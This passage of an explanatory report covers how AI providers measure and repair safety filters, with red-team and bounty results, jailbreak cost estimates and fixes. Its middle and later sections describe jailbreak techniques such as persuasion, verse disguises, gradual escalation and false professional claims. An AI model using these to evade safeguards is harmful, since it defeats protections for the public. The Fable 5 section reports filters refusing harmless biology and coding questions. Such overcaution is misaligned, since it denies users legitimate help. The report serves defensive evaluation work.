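The formula can also give absurd results. In the example of a million exchanges, the average exchange has a 0.001% chance of being harmful, so a provider that considered a miss more than about 100,000 times as bad as a false positive would have to block everything. The provider should therefore estimate the harm from missing one exchange, which is much less than the harm from a completed attack if an attacker needs many answers.

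Because nobody knows these costs precisely, developers usually fix one kind of error and minimise the other. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two filters and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their main classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of the two errors, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, which makes sense because requests for attacks look so much like everyday programming questions.

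### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI's cascade begins by sorting messages by topic rather than looking for harm. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) describes a version in which the only topic was biology, and the second check was a reasoning model that compared the content with a detailed list of biological threats. The checks covered users' messages, GPT-5's calls to outside tools and its final answers. OpenAI kept a similar approach for later models in the series, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes added protections for cybersecurity.

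In OpenAI's tests, the topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI chose to favour recall and acknowledges that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

The 64.7% precision isn't comparable with the 2% in the worked example, because OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard material, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline scientific questions. Harmful items are much more common in such a test than in real traffic, which raises precision, but the harmless items are unusually confusing, which lowers it. The recall figure also comes from these hard cases, so it probably understates the monitor's recall on easier ones.

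The main attraction of a topic filter is that recognising biology is easier than recognising danger. However, it sends every harmless biology question to the expensive model, which could become costly for a product popular with medical students. It also misses requests disguised well enough to look like another subject. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm from the start, so it can pass most ordinary biology without a second check, but its task is harder and it is a simpler tool. There is no shared test of the two systems to show which catches more.

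### Filters that deployers can run themselves

A company that rents a model from a provider normally has no access to the activations, so it can't add a probe. It can instead run a published filter model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, Nvidia's NeMoGuard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, alongside the product. The company then controls the rules and the threshold, and doesn't have to send its customers' messages to another supplier.

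Buying or downloading a filter doesn't guarantee good results. *LionGuard 2* (2025) compares a small filter designed for local languages and norms with six other moderation systems, including products from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Overall F1 scores for the seven systems ranged from 30% to 70%. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 100% only if both are perfect. The small filter generally matched or beat the others, so the largest model won't necessarily suit a deployer's users best. The scores are low partly because people disagree about where rudeness becomes harassment.

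The comparison used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, which is a reasonable convention for research. But when scores are calibrated, using 0.5 means treating a miss and a false positive as equally bad, and a deployer that leaves a filter at 0.5 may be doing this without noticing.

To set a better threshold, a deployer needs a large sample of its own traffic. If a filter flags none of 1,000 harmless messages, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), six times the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reports. The deployer would need about 6,000 harmless messages with no flags to rule out a rate above 0.05%.

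### Harmless requests that filters block

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knowingly blocked this much because its tests had indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company used the term "safety margin" for the blocked questions that were very probably harmless.

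This margin soon drew complaints from users. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported complaints about refusals of harmless requests, along with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected more examples in July, including questions about mitochondria and cancer research. The product's own notice described the safeguards as "intentionally broad". Screenshots on social media can show what kinds of mistakes a filter makes, but not how often it makes them. Anthropic's figure of under 5% is also not directly comparable with the 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's filters covered more subjects. Still, a hundredfold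 difference is hard to explain by counting methods alone, and the obvious candidate for the rest is the breadth of the new rules.

When a filter blocks a question on Fable 5, a less capable Claude model usually answers it instead. This makes a false positive less harmful and so justifies a lower threshold than an outright refusal would. The fallback works best when the user can see what happened, because a user who doesn't know that a filter intervened has no reason to report a mistake and may conclude that the model is bad at the subject. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic decided to make Fable 5's safeguards on the development of advanced language models visible, and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff".

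In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology filter, described harmless uses in more detail with advice from experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests. However, its announcement gives no miss rate for either version, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from recognizing harmless questions better and how much from accepting more risk.

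The update mostly helped patients, students and doctors. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research, and it plans to give vetted users separate access for that work. Programmers had a similar complaint. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a government order had taken it offline, the company warned that a new cybersecurity classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

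An average refusal rate can hide this concentration. Suppose chemists send 1% of a product's traffic and receive half of its blocks. If the overall refusal rate is 0.05%, the filter blocks 2.5% of their exchanges, or one in 40. The split is invented, but it is realistic to expect chemists to be blocked more often than other users. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. A provider has to measure the refusal rate for chemists separately to find out how its filter affects them.

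### Languages other than English

Filters can also work less well for speakers of less widely used languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a set of tests for African languages, finds that every family of filter models tested scores highest in English. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of about 97% on the English tests, but *UbuntuGuard* warns that such English scores overstate how well filters work in languages with little training data.

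Better training data can apparently narrow the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a filter for English and ten Indian languages. The filter's F1 score on users' messages was 89.1% in English and about 1.2 percentage points lower, on average, in the Indian languages. On the model's answers, the gap was about one point. The developers ran these tests themselves, on a filter made for these languages, so a general-purpose filter may not do as well for a deployer.

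Good tests in languages other than English are scarce, so *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes another filter, had to use machine translations of English tests. Translation preserves the subject of a request, but it doesn't reliably produce the slang, local insults or mixture of languages that real users type.

F1 also combines misses and false positives, so the deployer can't tell from it which error a filter makes more often in a given language. A filter that misses more harmful messages in Yoruba gives attackers a language to switch to, whereas one that blocks more harmless messages in Yoruba mainly inconveniences people asking ordinary questions. To check for false positives, the deployer can run a few thousand harmless messages written by speakers of each language through the filter, then set separate thresholds for languages whose false positive rates differ.

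## Testing a filter against determined attackers

Providers can use ordinary traffic to measure a filter's false positives, but it is a poor measure of the filter's misses because very few ordinary users try hard to get past it. To test the filter against determined attackers, the provider has to arrange the attacks itself. It can replay old attacks, run software that searches for new ones, offer the public a reward for beating the filter, or hire specialists. These tests can give very different results for the same product, partly because the attackers' skill, time and information vary from test to test.

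### Replaying known attacks

The easiest test to run is a fixed set of attacks that the provider repeats after every change. The result is a success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer. Because every version of the filter faces the same attacks, the provider can compare versions and notice when a change has reopened an old weakness. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming to compare designs for their linear probe. Doing this with live testers would have been far too slow. The best design let about 1.4% of attacks through.

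Developers train filters on known attacks, so a filter can score well on a test because it was trained on the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested only on exchanges from people whose work had never entered the training data. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly took half of the attacks in each fixed test from an AI attacker that had not been used in training.

Tests that replay stored attacks don't capture how a person would try something else after a refusal. The success rate is also an average, which can hide a pattern in the failures. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, for example, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. If those failures all rely on the same method, it may be a universal jailbreak, whereas scattered failures would each help an attacker with only one question.

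### Searching for new attacks with software

In another of OpenAI's tests, automated attackers question Astra over several turns and adjust their strategy based on its answers. OpenAI plots the model's success against the number of attacks it has to withstand, which shows how quickly the protection declines as the attacker gets more attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a much larger search. The company used over 700,000 hours of GPU time, or about 80 chips running for a year, to look for universal jailbreaks that would get past both the model's refusals and its filters. OpenAI tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards running, the jailbreak initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, this jailbreak's success rate fell to 0%, but a different attack could still work.

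Automated attacks also allow outsiders to compare providers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, broke known jailbreaks into components and built a toolkit that recombines them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports running several hundred thousand prompts against four models and calculating what an attacker with the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

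These prices assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when it allowed for real expertise. It also withheld some attacks from the test and warns that a model with no universal jailbreak on the leaderboard is not necessarily secure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute presented an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

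### Paying the public and hiring experts

In a bounty programme, the provider opens the product to outside testers and pays those who break it. Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for one method that would get detailed answers to all of them. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. The main advantage of a bounty over a small team is that it attracts people with very different ideas. But the provider can't be sure that the best attackers will take part, or that someone who finds a good jailbreak will report it.

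An expert red team has fewer people but more skill, and usually far more information. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and versions of the model with some protections removed. Testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitored the conversation. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that testers could attack the others separately.

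With this access, the team can see why an attack failed, whereas an outside attacker usually sees only a refusal. Experts therefore find weaknesses sooner than equally skilled outsiders would, which is useful if the aim is to repair them. An attack that takes the experts six hours would probably take a criminal longer, but nobody has a good estimate of how much longer.

### Running the filter without blocking

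A shadow deployment can measure refusals and the computation a filter uses, as it did for Cunningham and colleagues, but it is nearly useless for testing resistance to attack. The new filter blocks nothing during the trial, so the few attackers in the traffic have no reason to change their methods. The provider also can't count the harmful exchanges that the filter misses unless somebody finds them another way.

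Later tests still have to cover the whole product as users will get it, because even a very good classifier can't catch messages that a configuration error routes around it. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks.

### What counts as breaking the filter

A filter can technically fail by letting through forbidden text that is too vague to help anyone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore graded the answers. They first got answers to the eight questions from a model without safeguards and used them to write a rubric listing the points a useful answer should contain. An attack succeeded on a question if its answer scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. If the unprotected answer covered 12 points, for example, the attack had to cover six.

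They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. An attack that got half the detail on six questions would therefore count, even though one that got perfect answers to five would not. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the provider has to keep it the same to compare results.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand attempts as its main measure, to adjust for some systems receiving far more attempts than others. Cunningham and colleagues counted only attempts by users who had more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other things.

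The number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak is closer to what an attacker would care about, since it indicates how much work an attack requires. But it depends heavily on who did the work, and participants in a bounty programme report their own hours. It also covers only the time spent finding the jailbreak, and reusing one may take minutes.

Another useful measure is how much of its ability the model keeps during an attack. Many jailbreaks make the model work in an awkward format, which causes mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing would get about 25%. An attacker who used the second method to get past the filter would receive mostly bad advice.

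However, some jailbreaks barely reduce a model's capabilities. When OpenAI switched off blocking, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the best automated jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. A provider therefore can't assume that attackers will end up with a much weaker model.

### The bounty results for Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues tested the previous filters and three new designs of their own in this way. The table's last column, calculated from their counts, gives the range of true rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming the attempts were independent.

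| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | about 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

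Participants estimated that the four attacks that got the last-generation system to answer every question took an average of 27 hours to develop. The equivalent attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. All five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the person who found its one vulnerability needed 30 hours.

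The zeros for the last two systems do not prove that those systems have no universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system could also have some that the bounty programme missed.

The zeros also depend on a strict definition of "universal". Cunningham and colleagues first define a universal jailbreak as one that works on most of the questions in a domain. The attack on the final system got answers to at least six of the eight questions, with half the detail of an unprotected model, so it seems to meet that definition. But when they claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, they mean one that gets answers to all eight.

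### Is the final system harder to break?

The fall from 13 vulnerabilities to one isn't decisive, because the final system received only 198,000 attempts, less than a third as many as before. At the old rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, so finding one isn't very unusual.

The intervals in the table overlap, which doesn't by itself show that the systems are equally robust. A direct test starts by assuming that they are. The final system received 22.2% of the combined 893,000 attempts, so each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have a 22.2% chance of being in the final system. The probability that at most one of them is there is

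0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

If the final system were no better than the old one, a result at least this good would occur about one time in seven. Researchers usually want a probability below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established. If participants had made twice as many attempts on the final system and found vulnerabilities at the same rate, two in total, the probability would have been about 0.05.

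The evidence is somewhat stronger for the general approach of scoring the answer together with the question, which all three new designs use. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. The same calculation, comparing this group with the old system, gives a probability of about 0.045. But grouping systems after seeing the results makes it easier to find a difference, so this is only moderate evidence. It also doesn't show that the final design is more robust than the other two.

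Some test conditions also changed between campaigns. The old filters protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two designs protected Claude Opus 4, and the final one protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the difference between the first two models to matter much, because earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the filter. Before testing the two-stage cascade, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading rubrics, and removed the credit limit on attempts.

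These changes could affect the results in either direction. Rubrics help attackers see what they need, but free attempts may encourage people to send more careless ones, which would lower the rate per thousand even if the filter had not improved. The new rules also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions, so a participant with a method that worked on six of eight might keep trying for all eight rather than submit it.

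### Why attempts are not independent trials

The calculation above assumes that every attempt has the same chance of getting past the filter, but attackers learn from their failures. Someone's ten-thousandth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first, because by then they know which subjects the filter recognises and which kinds of wording it misses. Someone who has settled on a bad idea, however, may send thousands of variations with no chance of success.

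Many of the attempts against the final system were probably variations of this kind. There were about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. People could not keep inventing new attacks at that rate for days, so much of the traffic probably came from scripts that sent slightly altered versions of the same request.

Successes can also come in clusters, because a participant who has found one weakness may quickly find two or three related ones. If, say, one talented person found five of the 13 vulnerabilities in the old system, much of that system's poor result might be due to that person happening to take part. The intervals in the table are therefore probably too narrow, and the evidence is probably weaker than the probability of 0.15 implies.

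It is often more sensible to count the people who succeed than the attempts that succeed. Suppose 20 participants make 9,900 attempts each, and one participant succeeds once. The success rate is about 0.0005% per attempt but 5% per participant, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 25%. The rate per participant is far less precise, but it is a better guide to what will happen when another person of similar ability tries. Providers that report attempts should therefore also report how many people made them and how many of those people succeeded.

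### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute's tests mostly measure how much expert time it takes to break a system's safeguards. The standard for a break is demanding, because testers look for universal jailbreaks that produce answers nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards. They found such jailbreaks in every system covered by the institute's trends report.

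The institute took 10 minutes to find an attack on one system and over 7 hours to find one on a system released six months later. Both attacks concerned biological misuse, and they worked about equally well. The second took roughly 40 times as long partly because it had to be invented, while the first could be looked up. The institute searched each system only once, so luck could also explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

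The improvement is also uneven. The institute found that basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The same model could be much harder to break on biological weapons than on other subjects, and some malicious requests needed no jailbreak at all. The institute points out that a provider may build an extra filter for only one category, and that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 fit this pattern. On difficult test cases, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biological material but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity material.

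The institute found that models' capability was only weakly related to their robustness against attacks. It compared their scores on GPQA with how often they withstood attacks collected in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that a weaker filter monitoring it cannot.

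In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies attributes better resistance to investment in defences rather than to greater intelligence. The weak correlation doesn't prove this explanation; it shows only that capability is a poor predictor of resistance. But the explanation fits the institute's experience of working with developers, and FAR.AI's results, in which models released within months of each other differed more than a hundredfold in the cost of breaking them.

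The institute's later tests focused on cybersecurity. In 2026, according to OpenAI, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the testers couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

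OpenAI also reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and OpenAI had confirmed. This is evidence that OpenAI fixed known weaknesses, but it doesn't replace the missing test, in which experts would have attacked the repaired system to look for new ones.

For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, the two organisations worked in rounds. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. These seemed to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of offensive hacking, and some worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing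 to find similar ones.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for this same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI recombined known techniques automatically, while the institute's experts could read the monitor's reasoning and the policy's exact wording, and see the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. The institute had also finished several rounds before launch, so the public version was probably harder to break than the versions it had attacked. The results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol resists low-effort attacks well, but that skilled people with inside information can still break it. FAR.AI's result should therefore carry more weight for a customer worried about casual misuse, and the institute's for a government worried about a well-funded hacking group.

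### What a provider can claim after passing a test

When nobody breaks a filter, the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how many capable people tried. Four private red teams found no serious jailbreak in Astra. If each had an independent 50% chance of finding one, all four would still fail about 6% of the time, so their failure doesn't quite rule out, at the usual 95% level, that a fifth team of similar ability would have a 50% chance of success. If 30 testers try and none succeeds, a success rate of 10% becomes unlikely, because at that rate all 30 would fail only about 4% of the time.

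The example requirement for network intrusion, which allowed useful help with no more than 5 of 100 requests in 200 hours, shows what a justified claim might look like. If 30 testers each worked for the full 200 hours and none exceeded the limit, the provider could write:

Thirty professional security testers each spent 200 hours between March 2 and May 8 attacking version 4.1 of the product through ordinary accounts. None got useful help with more than 5 of the 100 requests.

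The provider could reasonably add that an untrained person working alone, the kind of attacker the requirement concerns, would probably do no better than the professional testers. It could not say that the product has no universal jailbreak, and it could say little about a criminal group with a larger budget or a novice who copies a method that someone publishes in June.

The version number matters because a test of one configuration may not apply to the next, as the GPT-5.5 case showed. The type of account also matters, because the provider can make a stronger claim if testers fail even when they can see the classifiers' verdicts than if they see only refusals. A claim based on a fixed set of attacks has to be narrower still, because it covers only those attacks.

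Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming even for providers with good automated tests, because developers can end up tuning a filter to a limited set of test cases. Until the next round of testing, a provider can accurately describe what earlier testers failed to do and which reported jailbreaks it has blocked. For GPT-5.6, the provider would also have to mention that the institute expected to find more.

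## How users get around filters and how providers repair them

People can get past a filter by rewording a refused question, giving a false reason for asking or switching to another chatbot. These methods are simpler than an expert's universal jailbreak. They weaken different safeguards, so a provider has to know which method a user relied on before it can choose a repair.

### Putting social pressure on the model

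A model learns to refuse from examples, and the wording around a request can make a refusal less likely. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues measured this effect in a Wharton business school study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances, including a steroid, an opioid and a precursor chemical. For each of seven well-known principles of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

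Another language model graded each answer as a refusal, a partial answer that left out details such as quantities, or a full answer. Its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Persuasion raised the average compliance rate from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt relies on | Control | With persuasion | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already answered a milder request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
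| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Other people's behaviour | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A respected expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |

The increase appeared in all 21 combinations of model and principle and was statistically significant in 19. The ranking of the principles is much less reliable. Compliance with the control prompts alone ranged from 19% to 57% with the same models and substances, so ordinary differences in wording changed compliance more than persuasion did on average. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking.

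The researchers deliberately chose substances that the models sometimes but not always refused to discuss, because they could not measure a difference on substances that a model always refuses. The results therefore don't show that these models answer a third of all dangerous requests. The grades measure how specific an answer is, so a detailed recipe with bad chemistry would still count as full compliance. In a preliminary study of GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model that did not reason before answering, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. That effect is much larger, but the difference between the studies is a poor measure of progress because the models differ in size and reasoning, and one task in the preliminary study was merely to insult the user.

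At these rates, a persistent user has little need for persuasion. If attempts were independent, someone who sent an average control prompt three times would have a 73% chance of getting at least one answer, compared with 88% for someone who sent a persuasive prompt three times. The provider should therefore count repeated requests for the same forbidden material, whatever their tone.

The main defence against social pressure is a separate filter that checks the content of the model's answer. Flattery may make the model more willing to write synthesis instructions, but the filter can still find the quantities and temperatures in the text. The provider can also train the model on persuasive versions of forbidden requests. Letting the model reason before it answers does not seem to be enough. In the study, the models sometimes identified the flattery in their reasoning, but persuasion still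 worked on average.

### Hiding the purpose of a request

A user can also disguise the request itself, for example as fiction or a technical exercise. Researchers at Italy's Icaro Lab put harmful requests into verse and tried them on 25 language models. The poems got past the safeguards 62% of the time, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025), a machine-written entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. An average this high suggests that many models had learned to recognise the usual wording of harmful requests better than their meaning, though the rates for individual models may have differed widely.

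Disguising a request mainly weakens trained refusals and input filters. An output filter can still catch an answer written in plain language, and Anthropic's exchange classifiers can catch some coded answers.

A prompt can produce a forbidden image without containing anything forbidden. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found a prompt that contained no request for gruesome or sexualised pictures but made ChatGPT produce both. An input filter would have to recognise the effect of that particular wording, but a classifier that checks the finished picture could block it regardless of the prompt.

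### Spreading a request over a conversation

A user who expects a refusal can start with harmless questions and move gradually towards the forbidden subject. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five user messages, with success rates of up to 88%. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits when customers doubt the protection built into chatbots. The 88% is also a maximum, which is weak evidence of the typical rate, and "information about biological weapons" can range from textbook history to serious help. The finding that no model resisted completely is easier to believe, because the UK AI Security Institute's experts found the same.

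The commitment result in the Wharton study supports the same conclusion, since the model was far more likely to answer a request after answering a milder one. Psychologists would attribute this in people to a wish to be consistent. A simpler explanation for a language model may be that a conversation already full of detailed chemistry makes more detailed chemistry a likely continuation.

Users can get past a filter that scores messages one at a time by spreading a harmful request over several messages. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a certain kind of message is five times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. After one such message, the chance that the conversation is harmful is only about 0.005%. After five, if each counts as independent evidence, it is about 3%. A filter with a threshold of 0.01% would pass each message if it scored them separately,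 but would stop the conversation if it scored all five together. Real messages aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower than 3%, but scoring them together still helps.

The user can respond by opening a new conversation for each piece. The provider then needs the account-level monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI already use, and must link the accounts of a user who opens several. These methods are slower than a filter and usually act after the user has received some of the answers, so they protect best against harmful projects that need many answers over a long time.

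### False identities and less protected products

Many answers are appropriate for a doctor or a security engineer but not for a stranger. If the product takes users' word about their jobs, anyone can claim to have the right one. This weakens every safeguard that is less strict for professionals, and false claims about age weaken the limits for minors in the same way. Providers can fix this by verifying the claim outside the conversation, as OpenAI does for its cybersecurity programmes, and by basing the model's refusals and the filters on the verified status rather than the user's word.

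Verification also helps honest experts, because a filter that can't distinguish them from impostors has to treat both groups alike. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

A user refused by one product can try another. FAR.AI found that some models are cheaper to break than others, so an attacker has little reason to keep attacking a well-protected model if a cheaper target could do the job. A provider can apply the same safeguards to all its own products, including older models and the programming interface, but it can't repair a competitor's. How much this matters depends on what the competitor's model can do. A weakly protected model is a poor alternative if it can't help with a difficult attack, but any image generator of reasonable quality can produce an abusive picture.

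### From a log entry to a tested repair

Providers sometimes discover a bypass in their logs. One sign is an account that receives a series of refusals on a subject followed by a long, detailed answer. But a harmful answer can also appear without any sign of a trick. According to Constantin, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in the summer of 2025, and biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". Log searches should therefore cover answers as well as suspicious questions.

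The provider can act against an account before it has repaired the filter. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures that interrupt attempts to get child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and direct the user to help. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT shows a warning and suspends the account for 24 hours, and that repeat offenders risk losing it permanently. The gradual penalties make sense because a single flag can be wrong. The suspension also slows down anyone who is refining an attack by trial and error, at least until they open another account.

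To repair the filter, engineers need a report that lets them reproduce the failure. It should include the complete conversation, the date, the product version and any non-default settings, most of which a screenshot of one bad answer omits. It should also state how many attempts produced the failure, because language models don't always give the same answer to the same input.

The fastest fix is to block the reported wording, but it is usually the weakest because a user can change a few words. Retraining the classifier on many variations of that wording takes longer but catches more of them. If the problem is a feature, such as editing photographs of real people, the provider can restrict that feature until it has a better fix.

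Engineers then have to repeat the attack enough times to notice if it still works occasionally. When Axios journalists tried a reported jailbreak on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), it repeatedly refused. However, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) also quotes Mindgard's explanation that prohibited images can eventually appear after repeated attempts. If an attack still works 10% of the time, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. Ruling out a 1% success rate at 95% confidence takes 299 attempts that all fail. Engineers should also test rewritten versions of the attack, which matter more than the original once the attack is public.

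The provider should then add the attack to the fixed set it replays against every new model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. The newer model blocked every harmful request that testers made directly, so a test without the old jailbreak would have made it look very safe.

Finally, the provider has to check that the repair doesn't block too many ordinary users, which is easy to neglect under pressure to act quickly. The classifier that made Fable 5 stricter with harmless programming came after a government order. According to Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, the Trump administration had told Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos over concerns that people could coax them into revealing security flaws in software.

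A better classifier can reduce false positives without missing more harmful material. Technopolis News reports that in early tests, OpenAI's new tool for detecting abusive images, which it offers to selected companies, flagged 48% fewer images than the method it was compared with, while catching the same number of abusive ones. If the older method flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, the new tool would flag 520, including the same 200. The number of harmless images flagged would fall from 800 to 320, which would help both the people who review flagged images and the users who uploaded them.

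### Why disclosing a bypass differs from disclosing a software bug

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the vendor privately, give it time to publish a patch and then describe the flaw in public. These methods apply only in part to AI safeguards. *From bugs to bypasses*, published in September 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security agency, explores how far they can be adapted.

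A software patch can often remove the error that an attack exploits, and the published attack then stops working on updated copies. A filter bypass, however, exploits the imperfect judgement of a classifier or model, and a patch may only make the bypass less likely to succeed. There may never be a date when a researcher can be confident that publishing the method is harmless. But if the researcher waited indefinitely, customers would never learn about the weakness and the provider would be under less pressure to repair it.

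Proving how severe a bypass is can also cause harm. A researcher can usually demonstrate a software flaw on a test machine without hurting anyone, but proving that a filter fails to stop child abuse images would require creating one. Fully proving a bypass for biological weapons would require collecting the instructions that the filter is supposed to withhold. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that more time spent on the Grok jailbreak would probably produce material "that will trigger police at your door". Researchers may therefore have to stop early and report a less serious result than an attacker could achieve.

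The same bypass may work on products from several companies, even if those products share no code. Mindgard's image prompt worked on both ChatGPT and Grok, so publishing it after OpenAI had repaired ChatGPT would still have exposed SpaceXAI's product. For software flaws, national response teams partly solve this problem because they can pass a report to everyone affected. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, allows the company in certain circumstances to inform such teams or the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, without the vendor's consent. A similar route for filter bypasses would be especially useful when a company doesn't answer emailed reports.

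### Mindgard's reports to OpenAI

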